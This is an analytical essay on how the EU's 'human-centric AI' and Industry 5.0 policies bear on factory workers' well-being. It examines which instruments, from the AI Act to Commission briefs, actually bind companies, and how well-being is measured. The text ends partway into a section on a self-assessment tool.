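# Human-centric AI as a policy goal in European industry: what worker well-being aims can and cannot require

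## What "human-centric" means in EU policy, and which EU instruments can bind a company

Human-centric AI is the European Union's policy term for artificial intelligence that serves people's needs, rights and well-being. The European Commission, the EU's executive, which drafts nearly all its laws, has used the term since 2018. In 2020 it began applying the same idea to factories under the name Industry 5.0. The term is now in the first article of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689).

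The term "human-centric" has no operative legal definition. A manufacturer who wants to know what the aim requires of a robot, a scheduling program or a camera has to look in other documents. Some of these bind the company, some bind only governments, and several bind nobody.

### Where the phrase comes from

The fullest early statement of human-centric AI is the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a type of policy paper called a communication. In it, the Commission traced the idea to its April 2018 AI strategy and described AI as "a tool that has to serve people", with human well-being as the ultimate aim. It also said that AI applications should enhance people's abilities, not replace them.

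The communication came out with a set of ethics guidelines written by the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which the Commission had appointed. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) had already taken a human-centric approach. The group received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists the seven requirements. The first, human agency and oversight, is that people should keep control of the system and of their own decisions. The other six concern technical safety, privacy and data handling, openness about how the system works, fair treatment of different groups, the well-being of society and the environment, and accountability for results. In Dataethics.eu's *A human centric approach to AI*, Gry Hasselbalch, a member of the group, called the human-centric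 approach the one perspective that framed the whole document.

None of the seven headings mentions working conditions. In the Commission's summary, the heading on societal well-being covers the environment, democratic processes and people's social skills. The closest thing to a worker well-being requirement is under human agency, where the Commission wrote that the "overall wellbeing of the user" should be central to how a system functions. In a factory it is unclear who the user is, because the company that bought the software uses it and the worker on the line may only be subject to it. When the European Parliament amended the draft AI Act in June 2023, it replaced "user" with "deployer", meaning the person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, which at work is normally the employer.

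Such loose wording is common in the field. The *Glossary of human-centric artificial intelligence* starts from the observation that research and policy documents often use different vocabularies, causing misunderstandings.

The Commission also had a commercial motive. Its 2019 communication presented ethical AI as a way to build a European brand and give European AI companies a competitive advantage. The Commission treated well-being and market success as one project and said little about what happens when they conflict. It wrote only that developers should address trade-offs between the seven requirements rationally and account for them.

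The guidelines were voluntary. The European Commission moved towards law with its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which set out policy options and invited reactions. By then more than 350 organisations had tested the guidelines' assessment list, and their feedback indicated that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. The Commission proposed binding requirements for "high-risk" applications. An application would generally count as high-risk only if both the sector and the particular use involved significant risk, but AI used in recruitment, or in situations affecting workers' rights, would count as high-risk in any sector. The White Paper also called the involvement of social partners (trade unions and employers' organisations) "a crucial factor" in a human-centred approach to AI at work, but it did not propose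 a duty to involve them.

### How it reached Article 1 of the AI Act

The Commission's draft of the AI Act had no paragraph stating the law's purpose. Parliament added one in its June 2023 amendments, which it adopted by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. That paragraph gave the law two equally ranked purposes, promoting the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy AI and ensuring a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights.

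Negotiations with the Council, where national governments sit, changed the order. The final text, which Parliament adopted by 523 votes to 46 according to a later European Parliament summary, puts improving the functioning of the internal market first and promoting the uptake of human-centric AI second. Protection follows in a subordinate clause that begins with "while ensuring". The new order probably has little legal effect. Both versions use the phrase "promote the uptake of" for human-centric AI, so on its face the clause is about getting more AI of a certain kind into use, without specifying the kind. Article 3 of the consolidated law, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces as it stood on 27 July 2026, defines dozens of terms, from "recall of an AI system" to "deep fake", but does not define "human-centric".

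Parliament tried to give "human-centric" some content by proposing a new Article 4a, under which everyone the law covers would make their "best efforts" to follow six general principles, among them that AI should serve people and respect human dignity and personal autonomy. For high-risk systems, complying with the law's detailed requirements would have satisfied the principles. For all other systems, the principles could be applied without creating new obligations. The only part with real force was an instruction to the bodies that write technical standards to treat the principles as outcomes to aim for. The article did not make it into the final law, and the number 4a now belongs to a provision on processing sensitive personal data to detect bias.

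The EU's Court of Justice interprets unclear provisions in light of a law's objectives, so the term "human-centric" in a purpose clause could decide a close case about what another article means. But there must be another article to interpret, and the same sentence also lists the internal market and innovation as objectives, which the opposing lawyer could cite.

### From expert report to technical standard

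An expert report has no legal force. The Commission said that the 2019 guidelines, for example, are non-binding and create no new legal obligations. In July 2020 the expert group turned them into a voluntary self-assessment checklist for companies.

A Commission communication or white paper does not bind companies either, but companies read it because it is a good indication of what the Commission will propose next.

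An EU funding programme binds only those who take the money. Legislation sets the programme's rules, but a company's duties arise from the grant agreement it signs. The sums are large. In 2019 the Commission planned to put €1 billion a year into AI from two programmes, Horizon Europe for research and Digital Europe for deployment.

Directives are legally binding, but they affect companies indirectly. Under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), a directive binds member states to a result and lets them choose the form and methods. The employer's duty therefore comes from the national law that implements the directive, and it can differ between a plant in Poland and one in Spain. If a government fails to pass that law, a worker generally cannot enforce the directive itself against a private employer.

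An EU regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly in every member state, to companies as well as governments. The Act's duties fall mainly on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A manufacturer that builds its own scheduling software and runs it in its own plant can be both provider and deployer, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supply for one's own use.

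Delegated acts and harmonised standards depend on a regulation, so they come after it. The Commission uses a delegated act to supplement a law or amend its non-essential parts. The law itself must grant this power, and Parliament or the Council can object to the act. Delegated acts can remove duties as well as add them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave the Commission until 2 August 2027 to specify where certain AI Act requirements may be limited because product safety law already protects people at least as well. These limits must not lower the overall level of protection.

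A harmonised standard is a voluntary technical document that European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request. If a company follows the standard, its product is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, while a company that takes another route has to demonstrate compliance on its own. Most companies prefer the presumption, which gives standards committees considerable practical influence over what a vague legal requirement means. In the Omnibus, EU legislators gave late standards as one reason why complying with the AI Act had become a heavier burden than expected. Parliament had seen a risk in giving these committees too much say over work, and one of its 2023 amendments would have limited standards for workplace AI to technical specifications and procedures.

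### Two treaty articles, two kinds of law

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and the treaty article a law is based on affects what that law can do for workers. Two articles of the TFEU matter most.

Article 114 allows the EU to harmonise national rules so that the single market works. It typically yields product rules, which set common requirements and a procedure for showing that a product meets them, and then let the product be sold freely across the Union. The White Paper argued for an AI law on these grounds, because the Commission feared that differing national approaches would fragment the market. Germany's Data Ethics Commission had called for a five-level system of regulation, Denmark was trying out a data ethics seal, and Malta had a voluntary certification scheme. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114, with Article 16 on data protection as a second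 basis, and the Omnibus also names Article 114.

This legal basis limits how far a law can protect workers. Article 114(2) excludes provisions "relating to the rights and interests of employed persons". Lawyers can argue about how far the exclusion reaches, since the AI Act does place some duties on employers. But Article 114 can much more easily support a rule that a monitoring camera must come with proper documentation than a rule on how many breaks the monitored worker gets. Harmonisation also tends to limit what national governments may add, because extra national requirements are the obstacle it is meant to remove.

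Article 153, the legal basis for social policy, allows the EU to adopt directives that set minimum requirements in fields including the working environment, working conditions, and the information and consultation of workers. Member states may go further. Article 153(5) excludes pay, the right of association, the right to strike and the right to impose lock-outs. On some subjects, including co-determination (a right of elected worker representatives to agree to or block certain management decisions), every government in the Council must agree. A directive under this article could regulate how software allocates shifts, but could not set the bonus that depends on them.

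Article 2(11) of the AI Act allows the EU and member states to keep or introduce laws on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, and to encourage or allow collective agreements that do the same. This is generous for a law with a single-market basis. Governments and unions can therefore obtain stronger protections than the Act provides, but Article 2(11) does not itself create any.

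### Five questions to put to any instrument

A binding duty is a requirement on a named party that an authority or a court can enforce. Five questions show whether a text contains one:

1. Who has the duty?
2. What must that party do?
3. From what date?
4. Who checks?
5. What follows a breach?

Small changes in wording can greatly change a company's obligations. The AI Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Since the Omnibus, the same companies must take measures to support its development, which is a much easier duty to meet. A law can also be in force for years before a given article applies. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its articles apply from different dates. A national authority, an outside testing body or the company itself may check compliance. Article 1 of the Act, where "human-centric"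 appears, does not settle any of the five questions.

### An assembly station with four AI functions

An invented example makes the differences easier to see. In a plant that makes electric motors, a worker fits parts at an assembly station beside a robot arm. Four AI functions run there:

- The stop function watches the work area and halts the robot arm when a hand comes near.
- The pace function sets the speed of the line, using the order book, the stock waiting upstream and recent completion times.
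- The scoring function logs each worker's assembly errors and turns them into a score, which determines who gets which task.
- The fatigue function infers from a camera how tired the worker is and alerts the shift supervisor.

The employer bought all four from outside suppliers, so the suppliers are the providers and the employer is the deployer. Each function uses a trained model that infers its output from the data it receives, so it meets the AI Act's definition of an AI system. A simple light beam that cuts the power when something crosses it would most likely not meet that definition.

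A supplier could truthfully market every one of these functions as human-centric. The stop function protects workers' fingers. The pace function could slow the line when people fall behind, the scores could match tasks to skills, and the camera could detect exhaustion before it causes an accident. The same software could also speed up the line until people can barely keep up, leave the lowest scorers with the worst jobs, and give the supervisor a record of who looked tired. The Commission recognised part of this problem in 2020, when it listed employers observing how their employees behave among the risks of AI. The effect on workers depends on how the employer sets up the software and what the supervisor is allowed to do with its output.

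## What the strategy papers promise industrial workers

Between 2020 and 2022 the European Commission published three papers on Industry 5.0, which contain the EU's main offers to factory workers under that name. None is a law or a formal Commission communication. All three came from the Directorate-General for Research and Innovation, a department that funds research and has no authority over working conditions.

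The name Industry 5.0 plays on Industry 4.0, a German initiative begun in 2011. Its founders wanted to modernise manufacturing by connecting machines, products and people through digital networks, so that plants could adjust production in real time. Many other countries copied it. By 2020, officials in the Commission's research department thought factory workers were being overlooked, and Industry 5.0 was their attempt to correct that.

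### Two online workshops in July 2020

The Commission tried out the idea in two virtual workshops on 2 and 9 July 2020. Most participants came from research and technology organisations, such as TNO in the Netherlands and VTT in Finland, or from public funding agencies. The attendance list has 35 names, including eight Commission officials but nobody from a trade union or a manufacturer.

The well-being aim came from the Commission, which gave these people a preliminary definition that already put "the wellbeing of the industry worker at the centre of the production process". The final definition, half a year later, adds one word, "resilient".

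*Enabling Technologies for Industry 5.0* (Müller, 2020), written for the Commission, records the participants' initial doubts about the name. Industry 4.0 was only nine years old and already had a reputation as marketing. Its original concept had included values for people and society, so Industry 5.0 offered little that was new. Most small manufacturers were also still far from using Industry 4.0 technology on any scale. One participant suggested "Industry 4.1" instead. By the end, the participants agreed that technology development needed to be better connected to social and environmental needs.

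Much of the report is a list of six groups of technologies. The human-machine interaction group includes collaborative robots, exoskeletons and "tracking technologies for mental and physical strain and stress of employees". The artificial intelligence group includes matching people's skills to tasks. So two functions of the invented assembly station, the fatigue camera and the error score that decides who gets which task, closely resemble technologies that the workshops listed as enabling a human-centric industry. The list sets no conditions on who may see a worker's stress readings.

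The participants thought that social impact is even harder to quantify than environmental impact. They saw corporate social responsibility as mostly a marketing concept so far, and thought regulatory incentives would be needed to take it further. They also warned that firms have to make money. Müller reported that if Industry 5.0 left out economic targets, there might be a few showcases while many firms stayed away.

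### What the January 2021 brief offers workers

The European Commission's *Industry 5.0* (2021) is a policy brief by three officials, Maija Breque, Lars De Nul and Athanasios Petridis, with a foreword by Mariya Gabriel, then the research commissioner. The officials wrote that European values and fundamental rights, including privacy, autonomy, human dignity and workers' rights in general, "should be binding principles". But according to the imprint page, the views are the officials' own and do not necessarily reflect the Commission's.

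Such notices are routine, but this one means that the sentence about binding principles does not bind even the institution that published it. A worker may be able to rely on data protection law or the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but would gain nothing by also citing the brief.

The officials described Industry 5.0 as complementing and extending Industry 4.0, which they praised as a technical and economic vision. But they complained that over ten years Industry 4.0 had drifted from its original principles of social fairness and sustainability towards efficiency. Under Industry 5.0, a company would first ask what the technology can do for people, and then adapt the production process to the worker instead of expecting the worker to adapt to the machine, as it used to.

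In *The Challenge of Socio-Technical Work Design*, an essay from the Technical University of Dortmund, Hirsch-Kreinsen (2026) disputes this history and argues that Industry 4.0 was never predominantly technology-centred. Germany's metalworkers' union took part in developing it, and the debate produced design criteria for digital work such as autonomy, teamwork and participation. If that is right, a union helped develop the supposedly technocratic programme, but none took part in the first workshops for the human-centric one.

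The brief's chapter on workers has three parts. In the first, on the worker's new role, the officials asked companies to treat workers as an investment rather than a cost, and to involve them closely in designing and introducing new technology, including robots and AI. Their best example is Factory2Fit, an EU-funded project. Its researchers built a virtual model of a factory where workers and other staff tested and developed ideas together. They also built a dashboard that gave workers feedback on their own achievements and well-being. The brief reports positive first results for both productivity and well-being but gives no figures.

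The other example is a typology of future "operators" by the engineers Romero, Stahre and colleagues. Each of its eight types pairs a worker with a technology. The super-strength operator wears an exoskeleton, the healthy operator wears a tracker, and the analytical operator uses big data. The typology describes ways to equip workers, but it does not show that they get a say in how fast they work or what happens to the tracker's data.

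The second part is about safe and inclusive workplaces. In 2017 the EU had 3.3 million reported non-fatal accidents at work and more than 3,500 deaths. The officials wrote that the three sectors with the most accidents are those where companies could fairly easily automate dangerous and strenuous tasks. They also hoped that exoskeletons would open physically heavy jobs to more women, and that AI guidance would help people with reduced mental abilities into work. They wanted mental health to count as much as physical health. They recognised the risk of burnout from being always online, and suggested wearable devices that alert workers and their doctors to critical conditions.

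An alert is a health service when it goes to the worker and the worker's own doctor, but the fatigue camera at the assembly station alerts the shift supervisor, who also decides on tasks and perhaps on contracts. The officials said that better working conditions must not come at the expense of workers' autonomy, dignity, privacy or health. They also wanted every worker to be able to get an explanation of an algorithmic decision and to give feedback if a tool undermines their dignity. This is the most concrete entitlement in the brief, but the brief doesn't name who must provide it.

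The third part, on skills, has two competing aims. The officials wanted everyone to have a basic understanding of AI, and they wanted more training, with workers helping to design it and companies playing a bigger part. They also proposed making technology so intuitive that workers would need no specific skills to use it. That would help workers who struggle with software, but it could also turn skilled jobs into ones where workers follow instructions on a screen, which would give employers less reason to pay for skill. The workshop participants had been more careful on this point, since they wanted companies both to adapt technology to people and to train people to use it.

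### The evidence behind the brief

The officials named five sources for their vision: broad social trends, existing EU policy, the actual speed of digitalisation in European industry, earlier work by their own department, and EU-funded research projects.

The third of these is the most informative. It reports that European industry was taking up digital technology gradually and unevenly. Some production lines were advanced, while some small firms still kept customer records on paper cards. The projects in the fifth are also relevant, since several studied working conditions, job satisfaction or mental well-being. But a list of projects with suitable objectives is weak evidence that the approach works, and apart from Factory2Fit the worker chapter reports hardly any results. The brief does not compare similar plants with and without human-centric technology, and it has no data on how work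 had changed in factories that adopted Industry 4.0.

The officials relied largely on opinion surveys as evidence of the benefits to employers. In one, 75% of millennials said they would take a pay cut to work for a socially responsible company. In another, of 1,000 workers in the United States, nearly three in four said that a green footprint would make a company more attractive to them as an employer. Survey answers about pay cuts are a poor guide to what people accept, and a company's green footprint is weak evidence of conditions on its assembly line. The brief also cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers report, according to which corporate values become more important to millennials once they have adequate pay and working conditions, which many industrial workers may not have.

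### Where the interests of worker and company diverge

The three European Commission officials wrote that "Industry 5.0 benefits workers as much as companies". If this were generally true, companies would adopt human-centric AI out of self-interest, so nobody would need to make it compulsory.

Some technology benefits both workers and their employer. A robot that lifts heavy motor housings protects the worker's back and saves the company sick pay. Companies also have a fairly good reason to look after workers who are hard to replace, since those workers can leave if the job gets worse.

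The company's and the worker's interests are harder to reconcile on the pace of work. Suppose the pace function at the assembly station finds that the line could produce 60 motors an hour instead of 55. The company would get five more motors an hour for the same wages, but the worker would have to do five more repetitions with less time to recover between them. Their interests coincide only if the strain leads to defects, sick leave or resignations that cost the company more than the extra motors bring in. With temporary staff, they may not cost that much. The brief's chapter on workers has no passage on line speed.

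The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other civil society groups, warns in its opinion on Industry 5.0 (*Przemysł 5.0*, 2025, Polish text) of more intense work in which technology sets the pace and people try to keep up. The Committee also expects more precise production planning to reduce workers' autonomy, as has already happened in highly automated logistics, where people carry out instructions from digital systems.

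Job cuts are the clearest conflict between the interests of workers and companies. The officials acknowledged that not everyone will be eligible for retraining, because some workers lack even the most basic digital skills, and wrote that society has a responsibility to support those who find no place in the transformed industries. So the company keeps the savings from automation, the worker loses the job, and taxpayers pay for the support. This arrangement may be defensible, but it does not benefit workers and companies equally.

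The officials conceded that early investors in Industry 5.0 could temporarily lose competitiveness. They recommended timing and coordinating the investments, but did not say who would coordinate competing companies. Hirsch-Kreinsen cites research findings that human-centred work design pays off economically only in the long term and often brings short-term costs and risks that are hard to quantify. He considers this delay a major obstacle. The short-term costs and risks deter companies, especially small ones with few resources.

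He also reports findings from his own research that complicate the other side of the argument. Low-skilled employees, for example in logistics, often preferred restrictive and predictable routines because they found them less stressful, and on various occasions employees rejected experiments such as group work. Workers who formed these preferences in bad jobs may change them in better ones. Still, the findings suggest that it is risky for a company or the Commission to decide what well-being means without asking the workers concerned.

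### Who was supposed to act

The last chapter of the 2021 brief, "Making It Happen", starts with ambitious proposals. It says that workers should be involved in every step of the digital transition, that companies should rethink their business models and invest in people as well as machines, and that governments might have to revise standard working hours, taxation and the link between paid work and social benefits.

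Then come seven next steps, and they are much smaller:

- raise awareness among companies and social partners, with an infographic and a web page
- promote the necessary technologies through the EU's research programme
- identify existing Industry 5.0 activities across Europe
- look for regulatory barriers to innovation and help companies to overcome them
- test new ways of sharing research results
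- use the features of Industry 5.0 as guiding principles for technology roadmaps
- contact the Commission departments responsible for other policies, such as social policy, education and tax

All of these tasks fall to the research department itself or its partners in research policy, and none requires companies to do anything. The only step on regulation is to remove obstacles to innovation. The plan to talk to colleagues is the only step that could have led to labour law.

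*Industry 5.0* (Dixson-Declève, Balland and colleagues, 2022) asked for far more. ESIR, an expert group that advises the Commission on the economic and social impact of research, completed the brief in December 2021. It called Industry 4.0 "not fit for purpose" in a climate crisis and said that Industry 5.0 should supersede it. The brief is mainly about the environment, but it was more specific than the Commission officials about power at work. It criticised governments for weakening collective bargaining during the previous economic crisis, and called for a culture of social dialogue at company, sector, regional and national level. It also called for public buyers to set clear conditions on the quality of the jobs that their suppliers offer. This form of social conditionality, which makes public money depend on how the recipient treats workers, could affect a manufacturer directly.

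Dixson-Declève and colleagues set a numerical target for employment conditions, which neither earlier paper had done. At least half of informal jobs should become formal by 2030. That target changes nothing for a worker in a motor plant, who most likely already has an employment contract.

The brief ends with an action plan, a table of what should happen and who should do it. The table omits the procurement conditions, collective bargaining and working conditions. The actors it lists include industry, investors, governments and NGOs, but no trade unions. A row calling for a regulatory system that speeds up compliance appears twice. The brief has the same disclaimer as the one from January 2021, so the plan would not have committed anyone even if it had been complete.

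Industry did not join the discussion until about two years after the first workshops, when representatives of a broad range of sectors discussed the ESIR proposals at a roundtable (European Commission, 2022).

### From human-centric industry to "AI first"

The Commission's main strategies on AI and industry carry more political weight than these briefs because the full Commission adopts them, but they contain less about workers.

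The introduction to the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence 2021 Review* (2021), a joint agenda with national governments, promises EU global leadership in "human-centric AI". On its web page for the plan, the Commission promises global leadership in "trustworthy AI", apparently treating the two terms as interchangeable. The first aims it lists there are to speed up investment in AI and to carry out existing AI strategies fully and on time. The plan's best-known target is to raise public and private investment in AI to €20 billion a year over the decade, but the Commission set no comparable target for job quality.

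In January 2025 the Commission published the Competitiveness Compass, its economic programme for the following five years. Its main aims are to close the innovation gap with competitors, decarbonise industry and reduce risky dependencies on other countries. Skills and quality jobs are among the supporting measures, and the Compass promises a Quality Jobs Roadmap. The Commission committed itself to cutting companies' administrative burden by at least 25%, and by at least 35% for small and medium-sized firms, but set no numerical target for any aspect of working conditions.

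The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (October 2025) aims to get companies and public bodies to use AI. Its strategic sectors include manufacturing and robotics. It encourages companies to follow an "AI First Policy", which means embracing AI while considering the risks. In a piece also titled *Apply AI Strategy*, Rudolf Kolbe of the European Economic and Social Committee describes a shift of focus from regulation to application, and asks whether Europe can deploy AI across the board and still remain human-centric.

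The Apply AI Strategy mainly offers workers training. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy* says the strategy helps workers by supporting AI literacy training in all sectors, while the Commission monitors AI's effect on the labour market. The Union of Entrepreneurs and Employers, a Polish employers' organisation, notes in its *Apply AI Strategy Policy Brief* (2025) that most EU workers report that AI makes them more efficient, but worries remain about the quality of their work and about losing their jobs. AI literacy may well help with the first worry, but it does much less for workers whose tasks their company is about to automate.

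According to *Apply AI* (2025), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, a new AI Observatory is to develop performance indicators and monitor the impact of AI. No one can be held to these indicators until they exist, and their value to workers will depend largely on whether they cover working conditions or only count how many firms use AI.

The heading of the strategy's workforce section, as Lewis Silkin quotes it, is about enabling an "AI-ready workforce across sectors". In 2021 the three officials wanted technology to be adapted to workers. They also wanted people trained for AI, which is sensible, but the Commission has largely returned to expecting workers to adapt to technology, the approach Industry 5.0 was supposed to reverse.

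### Critics who like the idea

The two best-known institutional critics of Industry 5.0 both support it. One is the European Economic and Social Committee, which adopted its opinion in October 2024 by 248 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions. In its English summary, *A people-centred economy must remain the focus of the EU*, the committee calls Industry 5.0 a valid approach but wants its economic, social, political, legal and technological implications better defined. In the full opinion, it asks more bluntly for facts to be separated from sales pitch, and for Industry 4.0 to be evaluated first, since companies were still far from using even that on a large scale.

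The Committee also proposed that employers inform and consult workers early, so that digital tools support human work rather than replace it and the gains are shared fairly. It wanted a safety net for people changing jobs, including arrangements for those who cannot retrain. This partly fills the gap that the 2021 brief left to "society".

The officials had anticipated the complaint about vagueness by calling Industry 5.0 an open and evolving concept that others should develop further. That was a fair reply for a discussion paper in 2021, but it was less convincing by late 2024, when the Committee was still asking what the concept implied in law.

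industriAll Europe, the European federation of industrial trade unions, has a tactical reason to support Industry 5.0. In its May 2024 position paper, industriAll Europe complained that EU industrial policy pays too little attention to its social side, and called Industry 5.0 a framework through which that policy could meet the unions' demands. It then listed what could go wrong. Employers could use algorithms to monitor workers more closely, which would intensify work and erode privacy. Jobs and wages could split between well-paid specialists in industry and low-paid staff in related services. Workers could lose autonomy as they follow instructions from a screen. A company could also put on wellness programmes as window dressing while pay stays low and jobs stay insecure.

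The unions' remedy is bargaining power, through stronger rights to information, consultation and participation, and room for collective bargaining. They also want worker representatives to get full information about a system, time to assess it, and outside experts of their choice before a company introduces it. These demands are far more precise than the involvement "in every step" that the Commission officials had in mind, because an outsider can check whether an expert was hired. But Industry 5.0 gives the unions no means of enforcing them.

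The federation industriAll Europe warned in *From Industry 4.0 to Industry 5.0* (2024) that Industry 5.0 might remain an academic concept. The paper's one company example rather supports this warning. At the electrical equipment maker Schneider Electric, robots are supposed to improve safety and save energy, partly because they can work with little lighting, heating or air conditioning, but a factory can only save energy this way where no people work.

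### Is Industry 5.0 losing its political weight?

On its current *Industry 5.0* web page, the European Commission says it has put the concept into practice by building important elements of it into four major policies: its approach to AI, the Union of Skills, the Green Deal with the circular economy, and the Industrial Strategy.

The Green Deal and the White Paper on AI can hardly be results of Industry 5.0, since the officials cited both as influences on it in the 2021 brief. The Commission was already promoting human-centric AI in 2018 and announced the Green Deal in December 2019, before the first Industry 5.0 workshop. The Union of Skills is newer and does concern workers, but again through training. For the Industrial Strategy, the Commission mentions global competitiveness and faster investment in research, but not working conditions.

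The Commission launched a Community of Practice in November 2023. It has more than 350 members, including social partners, and over 120 of them met in Brussels in March 2026, where they saw a prototype of a tool for organisations to assess themselves against the aims of Industry 5.0. The Commission also produced a roadmap for human-centric research in 2024. But the 2022 Industry 5.0 Award went to a project for recycling raw materials from solar panels, which is worthwhile but shows how easily a project can count as Industry 5.0 on environmental grounds.

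Hirsch-Kreinsen expects Industry 4.0, Industry 5.0 and the debate on human-centred work to lose political relevance. As far as he can tell, companies have played very little part in the Industry 5.0 discussion, and critics in Germany see the concept as needless competition for Industry 4.0. Efficiency is taking precedence in the economic crisis, and the Green Deal, which the Commission linked to Industry 5.0 from the start, is losing importance. German unions are turning from the design of work to saving jobs.

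His paper is an essay that draws much of its evidence from Germany, and he presents the prediction for the EU as an assumption. The Community of Practice is some evidence against him, since it drew 120 people to Brussels. But meetings and self-assessment tools show interest among specialists, and his prediction is about political weight. The Commission's recent wording supports him on that point, because it now promotes Industry 5.0 as a contribution to competitiveness and even to European defence. In a 2025 funding call, the European Commission's *System innovation experimentation for Industry 5.0 (IA)*, the stated aims are resilience and "sustainable competitiveness", and human-centric technology is one of the means.

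## How worker well-being is turned into criteria and measured

An inspector or a union can hold a company to "worker well-being" only if they can tell when the company has fallen short of it. Someone must first choose which dimensions of work count, pick an indicator for each, set the threshold between acceptable and unacceptable, and decide who will measure the indicators.

For noise at work, EU legislators have chosen an indicator, a worker's daily exposure in decibels, and set a limit of 87 after allowing for hearing protection. Employers must assess the exposure and measure it if necessary. For human-centric technology, the Commission has chosen some dimensions and drafted questions that could serve as indicators, but it has not set thresholds.

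### A roadmap with goals but no metrics

The *ERA Industrial Technologies Roadmap on Human-Centric Research and Innovation* (2024) is the European Commission's most detailed attempt to describe human-centric manufacturing. ERA stands for European Research Area, the EU's framework for coordinating national research policies. Consultants and research institutes did the underlying work, which included interviews, three workshops and a survey of about 150 manufacturing companies.

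The roadmap's goals for individual workers include empowerment, satisfaction, creativity, work-life balance and lifelong learning. Its goals for companies include growth, productivity and keeping staff, and those for society range from competitiveness to better health for workers. The researchers compiled these goals from the literature and conceded that none of the documents they examined precisely defined the effects or offered metrics for them. A company that raises productivity while its workers become less satisfied has met one human-centric goal and missed another, and the roadmap has no rule for deciding which matters more.

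The list of technologies is even broader, with eleven groups that include collaborative robots and exoskeletons but also smart pens, blockchain and 6G. Some entries could easily be used against workers, such as software that predicts a user's behaviour, real-time feedback on personal performance, and "persuasive interfaces" for optimising the shop floor. The European Commission defined human-centric technology in two ways. In the introduction, a technology only needs the potential to contribute to human-centricity, a standard almost anything meets. In the chapter on technologies, its positive effects must also be evident, so someone has to measure them.

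The researchers counted inventions using something close to the first test. They searched titles and abstracts for keywords and found 36,995 patent documents potentially related to human-centric technology. About 40% of the relevant applications for the European market came from Chinese applicants and 20% from American ones, and the research commissioner, Iliana Ivanova, wrote in the foreword that Europe was behind. This may be a fair worry about industrial policy, but a patent count measures what inventors write in their applications and can't show whether anyone's job got better.

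The roadmap is more useful on how companies organise work. It draws on Beyond 4.0, an EU-funded research project that studied the "learning capacity" of organisations, meaning their ability to adapt and compete through learning. The project linked this capacity to eight features of a workplace:

- work that still requires thinking
- training opportunities
- autonomy in cognitive tasks
- encouragement of workers' own motivation
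- teams that organise themselves
- social support
- supportive supervisors
- direct participation in decisions

Researchers can ask workers about most of these, and the project reported results. In sectors with higher learning capacity, employees had a better quality of working life, with less involuntary part-time work and more say over their hours. In highly digitalised workplaces, self-managed teams were associated with greater autonomy, and discussions about health and safety with lower psychological demands. These are mostly comparisons between sectors or workplaces, so other factors, such as higher profits or scarcer skills, could explain part of the difference. The project also found that learning capacity had stagnated in most sectors over the last decade, while factories bought a great deal of digital technology.

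To fill the measurement gap, the European Commission recommended a self-assessment tool with performance indicators, a certificate for companies that are advanced in human-centricity, and coverage of the subject in corporate reports. Companies would collect some indicators in a standardised way so that researchers could compare sectors and countries. The roadmap also raises the possibility of regulations that make human-centric principles mandatory in product design, or of offering grants instead.

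The recommendations leave the indicators to be defined later. The EU, researchers, industry and unions would share responsibility for measuring, so in practice no single party would be accountable for it. The timetable is long, with discussion until 2030 and implementation by 2035.

### What companies count as human-centric

The company survey behind the roadmap shows how much results depend on the wording of a question. The researchers asked companies which "human-centric aspects" they had considered when investing in new machinery, technology or software, and 77 answered.

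| Aspect offered in the survey | Share of companies that considered it |
|---|---|
| Worker safety, ergonomics and/or well-being | 88% |
| Automating tasks and creating efficiency | 82% |
| Job enrichment, such as learning and collaboration | 47% |
| Ethical aspects, including human autonomy and control | 40% |

The European Commission read these figures generously when it took them as a sign that a relevant number of companies focus strongly on human-centric factors. Efficiency counts here as a human-centric aspect, although it is the normal reason to buy a machine. The top answer combines safety with well-being, so a company that looked only at safety could select it. Autonomy, which is much closer to what the 2021 brief promised workers, is part of the least popular answer. "Considered" is also a weak word, because a buyer can consider autonomy and then choose the cheaper system.

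The researchers also examined whether companies "closer to human centricity" pay more attention to social and environmental matters. To sort the companies, they asked how relevant four activities were: identifying human-centred technologies, adopting them, testing them, and telling workers about their benefits. A company qualified if it rated any one of these as largely relevant, so it could qualify solely by rating telling workers about the benefits that way. Qualifying companies reported more social and environmental effort, but both the ratings and the effort were self-reported.

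The questions about worker involvement are better because they cover practices. Of 147 companies, 52.4% let employees propose improvements through a suggestion scheme. Just over 40% involved employees to a significant degree before adopting new technology or changing processes. Only about a quarter made much use of direct participation in decisions or of teams from different departments. So the most common form of involvement commits management to the least, since a manager can ignore a suggestion.

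More than 80% of the companies surveyed applied none of the survey's human-centric standards, which cover subjects such as ergonomics and the design of interactive systems. In interviews, industry representatives said that many existing standards were inadequate for advanced manufacturing and that they preferred more precise versions to additional standards.

Among 62 surveyed companies that had already invested with human-centric aspects in mind, the main obstacle was that the long-term benefits for employees were unclear. Of these companies, 14.5% considered this a large problem and another 41.9% considered it somewhat of a problem. Better indicators would help both the companies and their workers.

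The sample is small and describes an earlier stage of technology. When the Commission finished the roadmap in May 2024, 31% of the surveyed companies used wearable devices and 26% used industrial robots, but they mostly expected to use AI in the near future. The purchase decisions in the table were probably more often about robots and control systems than about AI that sets the pace of work or scores workers.

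### Fifty-two questions about people

The Industry 5.0 Community of Practice has a prototype self-assessment tool of the kind the roadmap recommended. The Commission's research department wrote the first version, and community members developed it further until May 2024, drawing closely on the research for the roadmap.

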